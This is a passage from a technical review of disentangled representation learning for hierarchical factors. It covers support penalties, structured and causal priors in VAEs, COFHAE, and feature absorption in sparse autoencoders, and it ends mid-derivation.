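$$\hat d = \sum_{i<j} \; \max_{u \in Z_i \times Z_j} \; \min_{v \in Z_{ij}} \; \lVert u - v \rVert$$

The method is named after the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest distance from a point in one set to the nearest point in another. The reconstruction loss prevents the encoder from shrinking all latents to a single point. The penalty can replace the KL term of a VAE or be added to it.

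For example, suppose that two factors range from −1 to 1 and every combination of values occurs, even if some are rare. The correct code fills a square and has no penalty. Rotating it by 45 degrees gives a diamond, and the corners of the square around the diamond lie at distance 1 from it. The penalty therefore rules out the rotated code, however strongly the factors are correlated. It cannot rule out rotations of Gaussian factors, because their support is unbounded in every direction. It also cannot rule out every nonlinear mixture. The construction in Locatello and colleagues' Theorem 1 maps the unit square onto itself, so that entangled code has full support too. Roth and colleagues accept this and rely on the biases of autoencoders to pick out the factors.

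### Results with the support penalty

Roth and colleagues trained more than 20,000 models on 3D Shapes, dSprites and MPI3D, with up to three correlated pairs of factors or with one factor correlated with all the others. They report gains of up to 61% in DCI disentanglement over standard methods. The table gives median scores, out of 100, on uncorrelated test images from 3D Shapes:

| Method | No correlation | One pair | Two pairs | Three pairs | One factor with all others |
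|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| β-VAE | 70.7 | 71.6 | 55.6 | 37.1 | 38.0 |
| Support penalty alone | 78.3 | 77.8 | 56.0 | 47.5 | 46.2 |
| β-VAE with support penalty | 91.2 | 80.9 | 67.6 | 47.9 | 63.5 |

On MPI3D, the best settings used only the support penalty, with no KL or total correlation penalty, and raised the score on uncorrelated factors from 25.6 to 32.8. An independence penalty was therefore unnecessary there, although on 3D Shapes combining it with the support penalty worked best. On dSprites, adding the support penalty to β-VAE roughly doubled the score for one correlated pair, but the score remained low, rising from 9.5 to 19.7.

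It is less clear that the penalty works by tolerating dependence, because it also helped a lot when no factors were correlated and the correct code already had independent latents. And in the columns for one, two and three pairs, the correlated factors hardly satisfied the assumption in practice. At the strength used, $\sigma = 0.1$, the rarest combinations of two correlated factors are $e^{50}$ times less likely than the usual ones, so no realistic batch contains them.

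When two factors are strongly correlated, the images form a thin diagonal band. If both factors run from 0 to 1, a missing corner is about 0.7 from the nearest image. Latents that encode the factors' sum and difference would leave much smaller gaps, so the penalty should favour that entangled code. The scores in the table average over all factors, so much of the gain may come from separating the other factors.

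Hu and Chen's comparison was less favourable to the support penalty, which gave 66.5% accuracy on their digit data and 46.8% on their dog data, compared with 79.2% and 55.6% for ordinary supervised training. These accuracies measure only how well the model predicted the parent, so they are weak evidence of whether the latents matched the factors.

### Robins without birds

Under strict gating, the correct code fails the support condition because a robin that is not a bird never occurs, so one combination of the "bird" and "robin" latents is missing. The noise-filled code passes if we test the sampled latents, because "kind" is both on and off in images without a bird.

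Roth and colleagues compute the penalty from the encoder's means, however, and this changes the result. The mean of a "kind" latent that is on half the time is 0.5, so the three kinds of image occupy only three points. Three points can form a complete grid only if they lie in one row or column, which means that one latent distinguishes all three kinds of image and the other is constant. The table compares these codes, with latents scaled from 0 to 1:

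| Code | Dependence given the labels | All combinations of sampled latents occur? | Support penalty on means |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "robin" | 0 bits | no | 1 |
| Noise-filled | 0.19 bits | yes | 0.5 |
| Merged into one latent | 0 bits | yes | 0 |

The merged code passes the conditional test because its other latent is constant, but the prediction loss would still reject the code because that latent cannot predict "robin". The support penalty uses no labels, so it cannot reject the code this way. With real images, the encoder could also get around the penalty by filling "kind" with an irrelevant feature, such as sky brightness, whenever there is no bird.

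Other hierarchies violate the support condition to the extent that they exclude combinations of factor values. The condition rejects separate latents for a picture's average brightness and the brightness of each half. In Boxhead, it rejects the correct code when every small hue must lie within 0.1 of the parent hue, but accepts it when distant hues are rare but possible (before rounding). In Spaceshapes, it would favour merging a moon's phase and a star's sharpness into one variable.

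### Training on recombined images

Jung, Lee and Hong build on the same assumption in *Disentangled Representation Learning via Modular Compositional Bias*. Their program encodes two images, takes each latent from one image or the other, and decodes the mixture. They use a diffusion model (a type of image generator), trained on the same dataset, to assess whether the result looks realistic. The program also encodes the result and checks that this recovers the mixed latents, which stops the decoder from drawing any realistic image regardless of the latents.

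On 3D Shapes, the method reached a DCI score of 0.84, against 0.72 for the best earlier method tested, and on MPI3D it reached 0.46 against 0.34. In a separate comparison on 3D Shapes, the score was 0.18 with neither check, 0.22 with only the realism check, 0.60 with only the consistency check and 0.89 with both. The mixing rule mattered even more, since a rule designed for separate objects, which can swap places with one another, lowered the score to 0.13. The method needs no labels, but choosing the rule requires knowing what kind of factors the data contain, and the method has no theoretical guarantee.

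With the correct code for the bird images, taking "bird" from one random image and "robin" from another combines "robin" with "no bird" one time in eight. The decoder must then draw something unrealistic or ignore one of the latents, which the consistency check detects. The noise-filled code always produces a realistic image, but when there is no bird, the encoder can't recover "kind" from the image. Only the merged code passes both checks. Each latent in this method is a vector, so one latent can hold the whole hierarchy, but "bird" and "robin" would no longer have separate latents.

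### Factors defined by their effect on the data

The conditions so far all concern the distribution of the latents. Matthes, Han and Shen (2025), in *Mechanistic Independence*, instead define factors by how they change the data. Let $g$ be the function that turns factors into an image. They consider several conditions on $g$, of which the main ones are:

- Disjoint effects: no pixel responds to more than one factor.
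- Mutual non-inclusion: two factors may affect some of the same pixels, but each also affects a pixel that the other does not.
- A sparsity gap: if one counts which latents affect which pixels, latents that follow the true factors need fewer such links than any mixture.
- Additivity: the image is a sum of separate contributions from each factor, so $\partial^2 g / \partial s_i \partial s_j = 0$.

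For each condition, they prove that a learned decoder that also meets it recovers the factors, up to reordering and invertible changes within each factor. The result requires that no factor can be split into smaller independent ones, and some versions have further requirements. The factors can have almost any joint distribution that is positive throughout their range.

For example, suppose height changes 60 pixels of an image and foot length changes 20 others. The correct code has 80 links between latents and pixels. In the sum-and-difference code, each latent affects all 80 pixels, so there are 160 links. The residual code has 100, because changing height at a fixed residual also changes foot length. These counts are the same at any correlation, so the sparsity condition selects the correct code without information about how height and foot length are related.

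A child often changes only a detail of its parent, though. A typical case is the red breast of a robin, which lies within the outline of the bird. Suppose that a parent affects 100 pixels and its child affects 20 of the same ones, for a total of 120 links between latents and pixels. A mixed latent could change the parent and adjust the child just enough to cancel the effect on one shared pixel. This latent has 99 links, which with the child's 20 makes 119, so the mixed representation is sparser than the true one. Mutual non-inclusion also fails, because the parent affects every pixel that the child does.

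Matthes and colleagues assume that every factor can vary freely, at least a little, from any starting point, so their theory does not cover strict gating. Yes-or-no factors such as "bird" and "robin" cannot change by small amounts. Making the child factor continuous does not solve this, because changing the phase has no effect on the image when the object is a star. Aggregation also violates the assumption, since the average brightness cannot change while the brightness of both halves stays the same.

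The conditions are demanding even for ordinary scenes. Requiring disjoint effects rules out shadows, reflections, transparency and objects that partly hide each other, and requiring additivity still rules out most of these. The sparsity gap condition allows more overlap. For factors that are single numbers, it holds whenever each factor shares less than half of its pixels with the others. But nobody can optimise the sparsity gap directly, so Matthes and colleagues trained with a substitute that penalises pixels for responding to several latents. On synthetic data, this worked when the overlap was small, but training got stuck more often as the overlap grew. The experiment used independent Gaussian factors, so it did not test the theory's main advantage, which is that it allows factors to be dependent.

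### Which hierarchies each condition suits

The three relations between parent and child affect the conditions differently. The table shows when the correct code can pass, but training may still not find it.

| Condition | Gating | Parent influences child | Aggregation | What it needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conditional independence | passes | passes | passes | labels with few values, or good clusters |
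| Full support | fails | passes if every combination occurs | fails | no labels, but rare combinations must appear in the data |
| Separate effects on the data | not covered | passes if parent and child each have effects of their own | not covered | no labels, but the right kind of image-forming process |

Conditional independence is the only one of the three that the correct code satisfies for all hierarchies, but it requires the most information about each image. It is most useful when the relation between parent and child may change, for example when a model is trained on images of adults and used on images of children, whose feet have different proportions. When the relation is fixed by definition, as with birds and robins, enforcing the condition can only discard evidence. Models that learn a hierarchy can apply a similar penalty only to latents that are active together.

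The support condition could also work inside a gated hierarchy if applied only to factors that can combine freely, such as a moon's phase and position. But choosing those factors requires at least part of the hierarchy in advance, for example the fact that a star has no phase.

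## Building the hierarchy into the model

The correct code scores badly against a factorised prior because its latents are dependent. Two ways to remove this conflict are to weaken the independence condition and to replace the factorised prior with a structured prior that includes the dependence between the factors.

### Moving the dependence into the prior

Mathieu, Rainforth and colleagues (2019), in *Disentangling Disentanglement in Variational Autoencoders*, argue that any structure one wants in the latents belongs in the prior, not in an independence penalty. They set two requirements. The encodings of different images should overlap to a suitable degree, neither so little that the latents become a lookup table nor so much that they store nothing. The pooled distribution $q(z)$ should also match the prior. Their objective has a weight for each:

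$$\mathcal{L}_{\alpha,\beta}(x) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z \mid x)}\big[\log p(x \mid z)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z \mid x)\,\|\,p(z)\big) - \alpha\, \mathbb{D}\big(q(z),\,p(z)\big)$$

Here $\mathbb{D}$ measures how far apart two distributions are. The last term favours independent latents if the prior is factorised, but if the prior contains a hierarchy, it favours latents with the same dependence as that hierarchy. A total correlation penalty, by contrast, favours independence under any prior.

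In the bird example, the structured prior is the table of joint probabilities, written as $p(\text{bird})\,p(\text{robin} \mid \text{bird})$. The "bird" latent then adds 1 bit to the KL term of every image. The "robin" latent adds another bit only when there is a bird, because the prior already excludes robins that are not birds. The correct code therefore averages 1.5 bits instead of 1.811, which removes the excess that $\beta$ multiplied.

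If the prior for height and foot length is Gaussian with their true correlation of 0.8, the disadvantage shifts from the correct code to the sum-and-difference code. The correct code fits this prior exactly, while the sum-and-difference code falls 0.74 bits short, even if we rescale its latents as favourably as possible.

Both calculations assume a prior fixed in advance. A learned prior can adapt to entangled codes too. For example, the noise-filled code has two independent fair bits, and a learned prior can set $p(\text{kind} \mid \text{bird})$ to one half. This code then also averages 1.5 bits and ties with the correct one. Some codes tie with the correct one even under a fixed prior, such as the code that replaces foot length with $1.6\,c_1 - c_2$.

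Something else must therefore select the correct code. Mathieu and colleagues think the encoder's noise can often select it, because noise favours smooth, simple codes. The main exception they name is rotation under a standard Gaussian prior. Simon and colleagues also doubt that the prior is the main cause of disentanglement. They point to normalizing flows, which are invertible networks that turn data into latents. Flows trained with a factorised prior have the same total correlation penalty as a VAE but generally do not disentangle.

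Mathieu and colleagues' experiments support a narrower claim than their argument does. On dSprites, Gaussian priors with unequal variances gave better disentanglement than the standard prior at the same reconstruction error, and learning the variances helped further. Raising $\beta$ with the standard prior did not help. But the latents are still independent under these priors, so the improvement came from excluding rotations, not from allowing dependence.

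They also tested a four-cluster prior and a sparse prior, in which each latent is usually close to zero. The sparse prior is the closest to gating, since a latent near zero could stand for an absent child. But it switches each latent off independently, so it cannot represent the rule that "robin" must be off whenever "bird" is. None of the three tests included a parent and a child.

Mathieu and colleagues accept that choosing a prior is subjective, and reply that choosing independence is subjective too.

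### Layers with and without dependence

Many models described as hierarchical have several layers of latents but no dependence between them. In the variational ladder autoencoder, or VLAE, different latents enter the network at different depths. Latents that pass through many layers of the decoder can control abstract features, while those that enter near the end control details. Li, Murkute and colleagues (2020), in *Progressive Learning and Disentanglement of Hierarchical Representations*, train such a model one layer at a time and call the result pro-VLAE:

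1. Training starts with only the deepest latents, so the network learns the most abstract features first.
2. The program adds the next group of latents and increases their influence gradually over 5,000 training steps, which avoids a sudden shock to the network.
3. It repeats this until every layer is in use.

On dSprites and 3D Shapes, pro-VLAE clearly beat β-VAE and VLAE on MIG and on a companion score that penalises latents for merging factors, but its lead was smaller on the FactorVAE score. Li and colleagues trained three to five models per setting and averaged the best three, which somewhat inflates the scores for every method.

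Both datasets have independent factors, and pro-VLAE's prior, $\prod_l p(z_l)$, makes every latent independent of the others. Chen and colleagues therefore call such models "effectively standard VAEs" from a probabilistic point of view. The argument against independence applies to them unchanged, because the correct code still has an excess of 0.311 bits whatever layers "bird" and "robin" are in.

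Ladder VAEs do put dependence in the prior. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) describes priors of this kind as a chain in which each layer sets the distribution of the one below:

$$p(z) = p(z_L)\prod_{l=1}^{L-1} p(z_l \mid z_{l+1},\dots,z_L)$$

To generate an image, the model draws the top layer, then each lower layer in turn, and finally the image. The KL term compares, in the same order, each layer's latents with what the layers above predict. If "bird" is in the upper layer and "robin" in the lower one, their joint probability is exactly $p(\text{bird})\,p(\text{robin} \mid \text{bird})$.

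However, a dependent prior allows the model to learn a hierarchy but does not require it to, because nothing assigns the factors to particular layers. The chain $p(\text{robin})\,p(\text{bird} \mid \text{robin})$ gives the same joint probabilities, so the model could equally put the child in the top layer. It could also store everything in one layer. Li and colleagues cite a proof that a stack of latent layers, when fully optimised, is equivalent to a model with a single layer.

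### Different penalties for different groups

Another option is to keep an independence penalty but apply it unevenly. Esmaeili, Bozkurt and colleagues (2018), in *Structured Disentangled Representations*, divide the latents into groups $z_g$ and split the divergence between $q(z)$ and the prior accordingly:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z)\,\|\,p(z)\big) = \mathbb{E}_{q(z)}\left[\log\frac{q(z)}{\prod_g q(z_g)} - \log\frac{p(z)}{\prod_g p(z_g)}\right] + \sum_g D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(q(z_g)\,\|\,p(z_g)\big)$$

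The expectation concerns dependence between groups. If the prior is factorised, the prior's part of the expectation vanishes, leaving an ordinary total correlation between groups. Each term in the sum splits again in the same way, into dependence within the group and a separate term for each latent. HFVAE weights dependence between groups by $\beta$ and dependence within groups by $\gamma$.

The most relevant HFVAE experiment used messages from 20 internet newsgroups as data and topics as latents. HFVAE had two groups of 25 topics, with $\beta = 0.1$ and $\gamma = 4$, so topics could depend on each other across groups but only weakly within them. It found distinct but correlated topics, such as religion and Middle Eastern politics, while a model with the standard objective found no significant correlations. HFVAE also relied substantially on only 11 topics, while the standard model used all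 50. Nobody knows the true topics, so the experiment shows that HFVAE can learn correlated latents but not that these latents are correct.

On dSprites, where the factors are known and independent, HFVAE did no better than the three other methods. It averaged 0.63 on the FactorVAE score, and they averaged 0.62 or 0.63.

For a hierarchy, the groups must match the tree. One might put parents in one group and children in another, with a low weight between the groups. At $\beta = 0.1$, the excess for "bird" and "robin" would fall to 0.03 bits. But siblings are often dependent too. If "robin" and "other bird" each have a latent in the child group, they share 0.12 bits because no bird is both, and $\gamma = 4$ would raise the penalty to about half a bit.

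In *Integrating Latent Block Models into Variational Autoencoders for Disentangled Representation Learning* (2026), the prior sorts the latents into groups during training, so the user sets only the maximum number of groups. The experiments use handwritten digits and 3D Shapes. The factors in 3D Shapes are independent, so success there does not show that the method can group a parent with its children.

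### Boxhead

Chen and colleagues built Boxhead to compare layered and flat models on factors with a known hierarchy. Each image shows a coloured cube in a simple room, with a square on the cube that consists of four smaller squares. The square has a parent hue, and the four small squares have child hues that vary around it. There are three versions of the dataset:

| Version | Parent hue | Each child hue |
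|---|---|---|
| Boxhead 1 (strongest dependence) | Gaussian around the cube's hue, width 0.2 | uniform within 0.1 of the parent |
| Boxhead 2 | uniform | Gaussian around the parent, width 0.1 |
| Boxhead 3 (weakest dependence) | uniform | Gaussian around the parent, width 0.2 |

They trained two flat models (β-VAE and β-TCVAE), pro-VLAE, and a new model called pro-LVAE, which is a ladder VAE trained one layer at a time. Each was trained with two network sizes, four values of $\beta$, five random seeds and three datasets, for a total of 480 trained models. All had 12 latents, with the latents split equally among three layers in the layered models.

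The layered models generally had higher DCI disentanglement, both for the child hues and for large-scale factors such as the colour of the walls. Even small layered models could separate the child hues better than large flat ones. The layered models' advantage grew with $\beta$.

Pro-VLAE also belongs to the successful group and has independent latents, so a dependent prior is not necessary for this success. Chen and colleagues explain the advantage by capacity, without reference to dependence between factors. In a flat model with a high $\beta$, the latents can store little information, and small details are left out in favor of large features. In a layered model, details share capacity mainly with other details.

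Models trained on Boxhead 1, where the child hues depend more strongly on the parent hue, consistently reached a higher lower bound on the likelihood than those trained on Boxhead 3, but they had lower disentanglement scores for the child hues. Four hues that must lie close to a parent hue vary less than four that can spread widely, so they take fewer bits to describe. A model can save those bits by storing what the hues have in common, without giving each hue its own latent. The lower bound is therefore a poor guide to disentanglement when comparing datasets like these.

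Neither of Boxhead's two scores measures whether a model separates the parent hue from the child hues, which matters most in a test of hierarchy. The factors that Chen and colleagues list for the large-scale score are the hues of the floor, wall and cube, the viewing angle and the cube's size, but not the parent hue. The other score covers only the child hues. The parent hue may also have no visible effect of its own, since the four small squares appear to fill the larger one. In that case, a model can at best estimate the parent hue from the child hues.

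### Finding the tree from the shape of the data

Ross and Doshi-Velez study gating. Their method learns the hierarchy from unlabelled data, relying on the fact that a gated child changes the number of ways an example can vary.

They test it on two kinds of data. In Spaceshapes, every image has a horizontal and a vertical position, and each shape adds its own child factor, such as a moon's phase. Ships with a jet have a further child factor, the jet's length, so they have four continuous factors and every other object has three.

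Chopsticks consists of sequences of 64 numbers that form a line. The program draws a random line, then randomly either chops it or leaves it whole. Chopping adds a random offset to the right half, which may be chopped again, up to a maximum depth. In the four variants, the slope, the intercept, both, or one of the two chosen at random varies. Each variant has versions with maximum depths of 2 and 3, which gives eight datasets.

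Suppose only the slope varies and the maximum depth is 2. An unchopped line has one continuous factor, its slope, while a chopped line has two, the slope of its first half and the change in slope at the middle. If we plot both kinds of line by these two numbers, the chopped lines fill a two-dimensional region, and the unchopped lines form a one-dimensional segment inside it, where the change is zero. We can infer from the extra dimension that chopping adds a child factor.

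The first algorithm, MIMOSA, looks for this pattern:

1. An ordinary autoencoder with smooth activation functions compresses the data to slightly more dimensions than any example needs.
2. For each data point, the program takes its 40 nearest neighbours and finds the main directions in which they vary. The number of directions is the local dimension.
3. It merges neighbouring points with similar directions into pieces, joins similar pieces across gaps, and discards very small ones.
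4. If a piece with fewer dimensions lies within a piece with more, the larger one becomes its child in a tree.
5. The program converts this tree into a hierarchy of switches and continuous latents, and assigns each data point to a path through it.

This differs from clustering, which groups points by how close they are, because two nearby points can belong to pieces that run in different directions.

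MIMOSA recovered the exact hierarchy for eight of the nine datasets. On the ninth, the deepest version of Chopsticks in which either slope or intercept varies, it generally found 12 of 14 nodes. Points assigned to the same path nearly always belonged together, with a purity of at least 93%. However, MIMOSA left a quarter of the examples in its worst dataset unassigned.

The method depends on geometry, so it does not apply to every hierarchy. In the plot of height against foot length, everyone belongs to the same two-dimensional cloud, and its dimension does not indicate that either factor is the parent. The method could detect "robin" only if robins varied in a way that other birds do not, or formed a piece with its own directions.

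### Penalising dependence only where latents are active

The second algorithm, COFHAE, trains an autoencoder that follows the tree. The encoder produces a value for every switch and every continuous latent, and the program sets to zero all latents on branches the switches did not select. The "phase" latent is zero for a star, for example. Training aims to reconstruct each example, match MIMOSA's assignment of that example to a path, and keep the active latents independent.

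For the third aim, COFHAE uses a discriminator, as FactorVAE does, but shuffles each latent only among examples in which that latent is active. It exchanges phases only between moons, for example, because an ordinary shuffle would also give phases to stars and so penalise the correct code.

A calculation shows how large the penalty from an ordinary shuffle can be. Suppose that moons, stars and ships are equally common and the encoder is perfect. Exactly one of "phase", "sharpness" and "ship angle" is then active in each image. Whether a given one is active has an entropy of 0.918 bits, but the three together have an entropy of only $\log_2 3 \approx 1.585$ bits. Their total correlation is

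$$3 \times 0.918 - 1.585 \approx 1.17 \text{ bits}$$

A marginal penalty charges the perfect code for all 1.17 bits, and COFHAE's conditional penalty charges it nothing.

With the hierarchies that MIMOSA found, COFHAE had the highest conditional $R^4$ score, a measure of disentanglement, on all nine datasets. Its score was nearly perfect on six and somewhat lower on Spaceshapes and the two most complex versions of Chopsticks. The other methods included FactorVAE, β-TCVAE and two that were given the true structure of the discrete factors. None of them came close to a perfect score at any penalty strength, and stronger penalties often lowered their scores.

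These comparisons change many things at once, so the ablation, which adds the ingredients one at a time, is more informative. Ross and Doshi-Velez replaced MIMOSA's output with the true hierarchy and true assignments, and first report the results for Chopsticks with depth 2 and both slope and intercept varying:

| Model | Disentanglement |
|---|---|
| Flat autoencoder | low |
| With the true hierarchy | higher |
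| With the true hierarchy and assignments | higher still |
| The same, plus a marginal penalty | no apparent gain |
| The same, plus a conditional penalty instead | close to a fully supervised encoder |
| True hierarchy and conditional penalty, no assignments | far below the full method |

This is among the clearest evidence that the form of the independence condition matters. The marginal and conditional versions have the same architecture and information about the hierarchy, and differ only in which examples the program shuffles. The conditional penalty closes most of the gap to full supervision, so independence is still useful here, but it has to apply to the right latents in the right images.

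Across all nine datasets, the marginal penalty sometimes helped, though the conditional one tended to help more. On Spaceshapes and the two most complex versions of Chopsticks, even the conditional penalty did not reliably produce near-perfect scores. COFHAE assumes that the continuous factors are independent once the switches are set, and the data satisfy this because the program that made them draws the factors that way. Ross and Doshi-Velez call this a major assumption, though weaker than full independence. It would fail if, for example, large moons tended to be full.

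Conditional independence does not remove every ambiguity either. When a group has several continuous latents, they can encode mixtures of the factors and still be independent. Scores tended to drop when Ross and Doshi-Velez drew the factors from Gaussians, whose rotations preserve independence.

They also give a reason to expect hierarchies to emerge from compression. Suppose that seven eighths of the examples have one continuous factor and the rest have eight, and that each number takes 32 bits. A flat code needs eight numbers for every example, or 256 bits. A hierarchical code needs one bit to mark the type and then one or eight numbers, for an average of

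$$1 + \tfrac78 \cdot 32 + \tfrac18 \cdot 256 = 61 \text{ bits}$$

The hierarchical code is shorter because it does not describe children that do not exist, whereas the factorised prior used 0.415 bits to record "not a robin" when there was no bird. The example shows that a hierarchical code can be shorter, but not that training will find one.

### Causal graphs as priors

When a parent influences a child that always exists, a causal graph is a more natural prior than a tree of switches. If the noise terms of a structural causal model are independent, the joint distribution is a product with one factor per variable, as Komanduri, Wu and colleagues explain in *From Identifiable Causal Representations to Controllable Counterfactual Generation* (2023):

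$$p(z) = \prod_i p(z_i \mid \text{parents of } z_i)$$

*CausalVAE* (2020) introduced a VAE with a layer of this kind. As *D'ya like DAGs?* (2021) explains, the encoder produces independent noise terms. The causal layer turns them into related latents by solving $z = A^\top z + \epsilon$, where the matrix $A$ holds the strength of each arrow. A further step recomputes each latent from its parents, so a change to one latent carries over to its descendants. The model learns $A$ during training but needs the factors' labels to do so, and Shen and colleagues describe it as limited to fully labelled data. *CausalVAE* reports that, on synthetic and real images, changing one concept produced the expected changes in the others.

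Shen and colleagues designed their own method, DEAR, to work with fewer labels. Their negative result showed that a factorised prior can make an entangled model win even when labels are available, so they replace it with

$$f^{-1}(z) = A^\top f^{-1}(z) + h(\epsilon)$$

where $f$ and $h$ transform each variable separately. Apart from these transformations, each latent is a weighted sum of its parents plus noise. For height and foot length, the prior could be

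$$z_1 = \epsilon_1, \qquad z_2 = 0.8\,z_1 + 0.6\,\epsilon_2$$

This gives both latents a variance of 1 and a correlation of 0.8. The correct encoder now fits both the prior and the labels, so the two parts of the objective no longer conflict. Shen and colleagues prove that the optimum is disentangled for any positive weight on the labels, given unlimited data, networks that can represent any function, and a prior flexible enough to include the true distribution.

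DEAR requires labels for the factors of interest on some images, and the user must supply a graph that contains all the true arrows. The graph may have extra arrows, so the user can give just an ordering in which causes come before effects. Other factors go into additional latents with an ordinary Gaussian prior.

Shen and colleagues tested DEAR on drawings of a pendulum and a light, whose angles determine a shadow's length and position, and on CelebA's photographs of faces. Whenever they changed the "smile" latent of a β-VAE trained with the same labels, the mouth changed too. With DEAR, they could change the smile alone or let the mouth open as a result. Both options are useful in a hierarchy, since a user may want a child factor to follow its parent or to stay fixed.

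For a numerical comparison, they trained classifiers on the latents to predict a label that combines six facial attributes. One test used only 100 training examples. In the other, the label usually matched whether the mouth was open during training but not during testing, and the table gives accuracy for the group with the worst result:

| Model | 100 examples | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
| VAE with labels | 77.1% | 60.5% |
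| β-VAE with labels | 71.8% | 63.9% |
| β-TCVAE with labels | 77.1% | 64.9% |
| GraphVAE with labels and true graph | 67.9% | 50.5% |
| DEAR with labels and true graph | 83.5% | 76.1% |
| DEAR with labels and ordering only | 82.8% | 74.0% |
| DEAR with true graph and 10% of labels | 78.1% | 71.4% |

DEAR is clearly the best model here, but the table does not show that its prior is the reason. GraphVAE also has a causal prior and received the same labels and graph, yet it did worse than every model with independent latents. Shen and colleagues attribute this partly to its small number of latents, since its graph has to cover all of them. DEAR also trains with a discriminator instead of the usual VAE objective, which allows more flexible distributions. Measuring the prior's contribution would require an experiment that changed only the prior. The accuracies are also indirect evidence of disentanglement,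 because a classifier can do well with latents that are not perfectly disentangled.

### Who supplies the structure, and what happens if it is wrong

Recent methods mostly make structured priors more flexible, but some still need the user to supply the structure. *FlexCausal* (2026) represents each concept by a block of latents and allows nonlinear causal relations, but it uses labels and a fixed, user-specified graph. *Causal Flow-based Variational Auto-Encoder for Disentangled Causal Representation Learning* (2023) places no constraints on the causal graph. *Towards Identifiability of Hierarchical Temporal Causal Representation Learning* learns the relations between layers, using networks that turn the latents into noise terms that are constrained to be independent. This method needs time series rather than separate images.

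Simon and colleagues take the opposite course and aim to recover the factors without committing to a graph.

The effect of a wrong graph depends on the type of error. Extra arrows do little harm in simple cases. Given only the ordering for the pendulum images, DEAR reduced the weights of both unnecessary arrows to nearly zero. On CelebA it removed most of the unnecessary arrows but learned a strong one from being young to gender, which Shen and colleagues suspect comes from a bias in how the photographs were collected. Classifier performance barely dropped (see the "ordering only" row), but using this model to make a face look older might also change its gender.

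A missing arrow is worse in principle because it brings back the original problem. If the graph has no arrow between height and foot length, the prior is factorised and the correct code is again 0.74 bits short of the optimum. Good labels can still limit the damage, as they did in the earlier calculation with a factorised prior.

A model with a reversed causal arrow may score just as well on the training objective. If height and foot length are Gaussian, a model in which foot length influences height can produce the same joint distribution as one in which height influences foot length. The reversed model would learn the correct latents and fit the data perfectly, but changing a person's foot length in it would change their height. Only outside knowledge, such as the ordering that DEAR requires, can rule out this error.

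A model can also assume the wrong type of structure. DEAR's theory assumes that the factors have a smooth joint density, which rules out recording an absent child as exactly zero. COFHAE handles absent children but assumes that active continuous factors are independent, so it would penalise the correct code for height and foot length. A hierarchy with both gating and influence, such as a disease subtype with its own correlated symptoms, would need a combination of the two methods.

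There is little evidence from natural data with a known hierarchy. Spaceshapes, Chopsticks, Boxhead and the pendulum images are synthetic. CelebA has real photographs, but Shen and colleagues drew its causal graph from common knowledge, so a learned graph that agrees with it may still be wrong. Ross and Doshi-Velez suggest patient records and population genetics as natural tests of their method. Such data are noisy, and in preliminary experiments noise caused MIMOSA to mistake one-dimensional pieces for pieces with two or three dimensions. Those mistakes are hard to correct by tuning, because tuning would require labels for the hierarchy the method is supposed to discover.

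## Whether sparse autoencoders escape the problem

Interpretability researchers now use sparse autoencoders (SAEs) to search for concepts inside trained networks. SAEs have no total-correlation penalty, but they often lose the parent or child concept in a hierarchy, so independence penalties cannot be the only cause of failures on hierarchical factors.

### What the objective contains

An SAE's input is a list of numbers, called an activation, that one layer of a trained network computes for a word or a patch of an image. Its users assume that each concept has a direction in the space of activations and that an activation is roughly the sum of the directions of the concepts present, so the decoder is linear. An SAE usually has more latents than its input has numbers, but only a few may be active at once. This is because, as *Position* (2025) explains, a dataset may involve many concepts while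 a single sentence or image involves few. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (2026) relates SAEs to dictionary learning, an older method with the same goal.

The usual loss, in the notation of Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, is

$$\mathcal{L} = \|a - \hat a\|^2 + \lambda\,\mathcal{S}$$

plus, in some designs, a term that revives latents that never fire. Here $a$ is the activation, $\hat a$ is its reconstruction, and $\mathcal{S}$ penalises active latents. In an L1 SAE, $\mathcal{S}$ is the sum of the latents' strengths. A TopK SAE has no such penalty and simply keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents.

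This loss can contain an assumption of independence even though it does not measure dependence between latents. *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts* (Mencattini, Nikolaou et al., 2026) builds on a proof that minimising the loss amounts to finding the most probable latents under a prior proportional to $e^{-\lambda \mathcal{S}}$. Since the penalty $\mathcal{S}$ is a sum over image patches, the prior treats neighbouring patches as independent, although most objects cover several. In the paper's experiments, replacing it with a prior that links neighbouring patches improved the SAE's recovery of the true concepts in 288 of 300 synthetic settings.

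Their result concerns dependence between patches, not between a parent and its child. But an L1 penalty is also a sum over latents, so the same prior factorises over latents too:

$$e^{-\lambda \sum_j |z_j|} = \prod_j e^{-\lambda |z_j|}$$

Each latent therefore has its own price, whatever the other latents are doing.

### Counting active latents

Suppose every bird adds a direction $b$ to the activation and every robin adds a further direction $r$. The correct code has a "bird" latent that writes $b$ and a "robin" latent that writes $r$, so a robin needs two active latents. If the "robin" latent writes $b + r$ instead, the "bird" latent can stay off for robins, and one active latent still reconstructs the activation perfectly.

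Researchers call this feature absorption. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* describes it as the parent's latent failing to fire on part of the child concept. *Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a latent for female names that fires on "Mary" and "Jane" but not on "Lily", because "Lily" has its own latent. Someone using the general latent to find female names would miss every occurrence of "Lily".

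The L1 penalty also favours absorption. If $b$ and $r$ are orthogonal and all directions have length 1, the activations for a robin sum to 2 in the correct code and to $\sqrt2 \approx 1.41$ in the absorbing code. In a TopK SAE, absorption frees one of the $k$ active latents to represent another concept.

The absorbing code for the bird images has one latent for "robin" and one for "other bird". The table compares it with the correct code and with the noise-filled code, whose "kind" latent is random when there is no bird:

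| Code | Average number of active latents | Total correlation |
|---|---|---|
| "Bird" and "robin" | 0.75 | 0.31 bits |
| "Other bird" and "robin" | 0.50 | 0.12 bits |
| "Bird" and "kind" | 1.00 | 0 bits |

Independence and sparsity penalties both favor an incorrect code over the correct one, but each favors a different incorrect code. The one with independent latents is the least sparse of the three. An SAE could not use it anyway, because a linear decoder would add the contribution of "kind" to the output even when there is no bird.

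### When a shared direction becomes cheaper

The opposite failure is also possible, in which the parent's latent replaces those of its children. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *HiPACE*, call this absorption too, and calculate when it pays. Let $v$ be the parent's direction, with length 1, and let child $i$ have the direction

$$u_i = v + \alpha r_i$$

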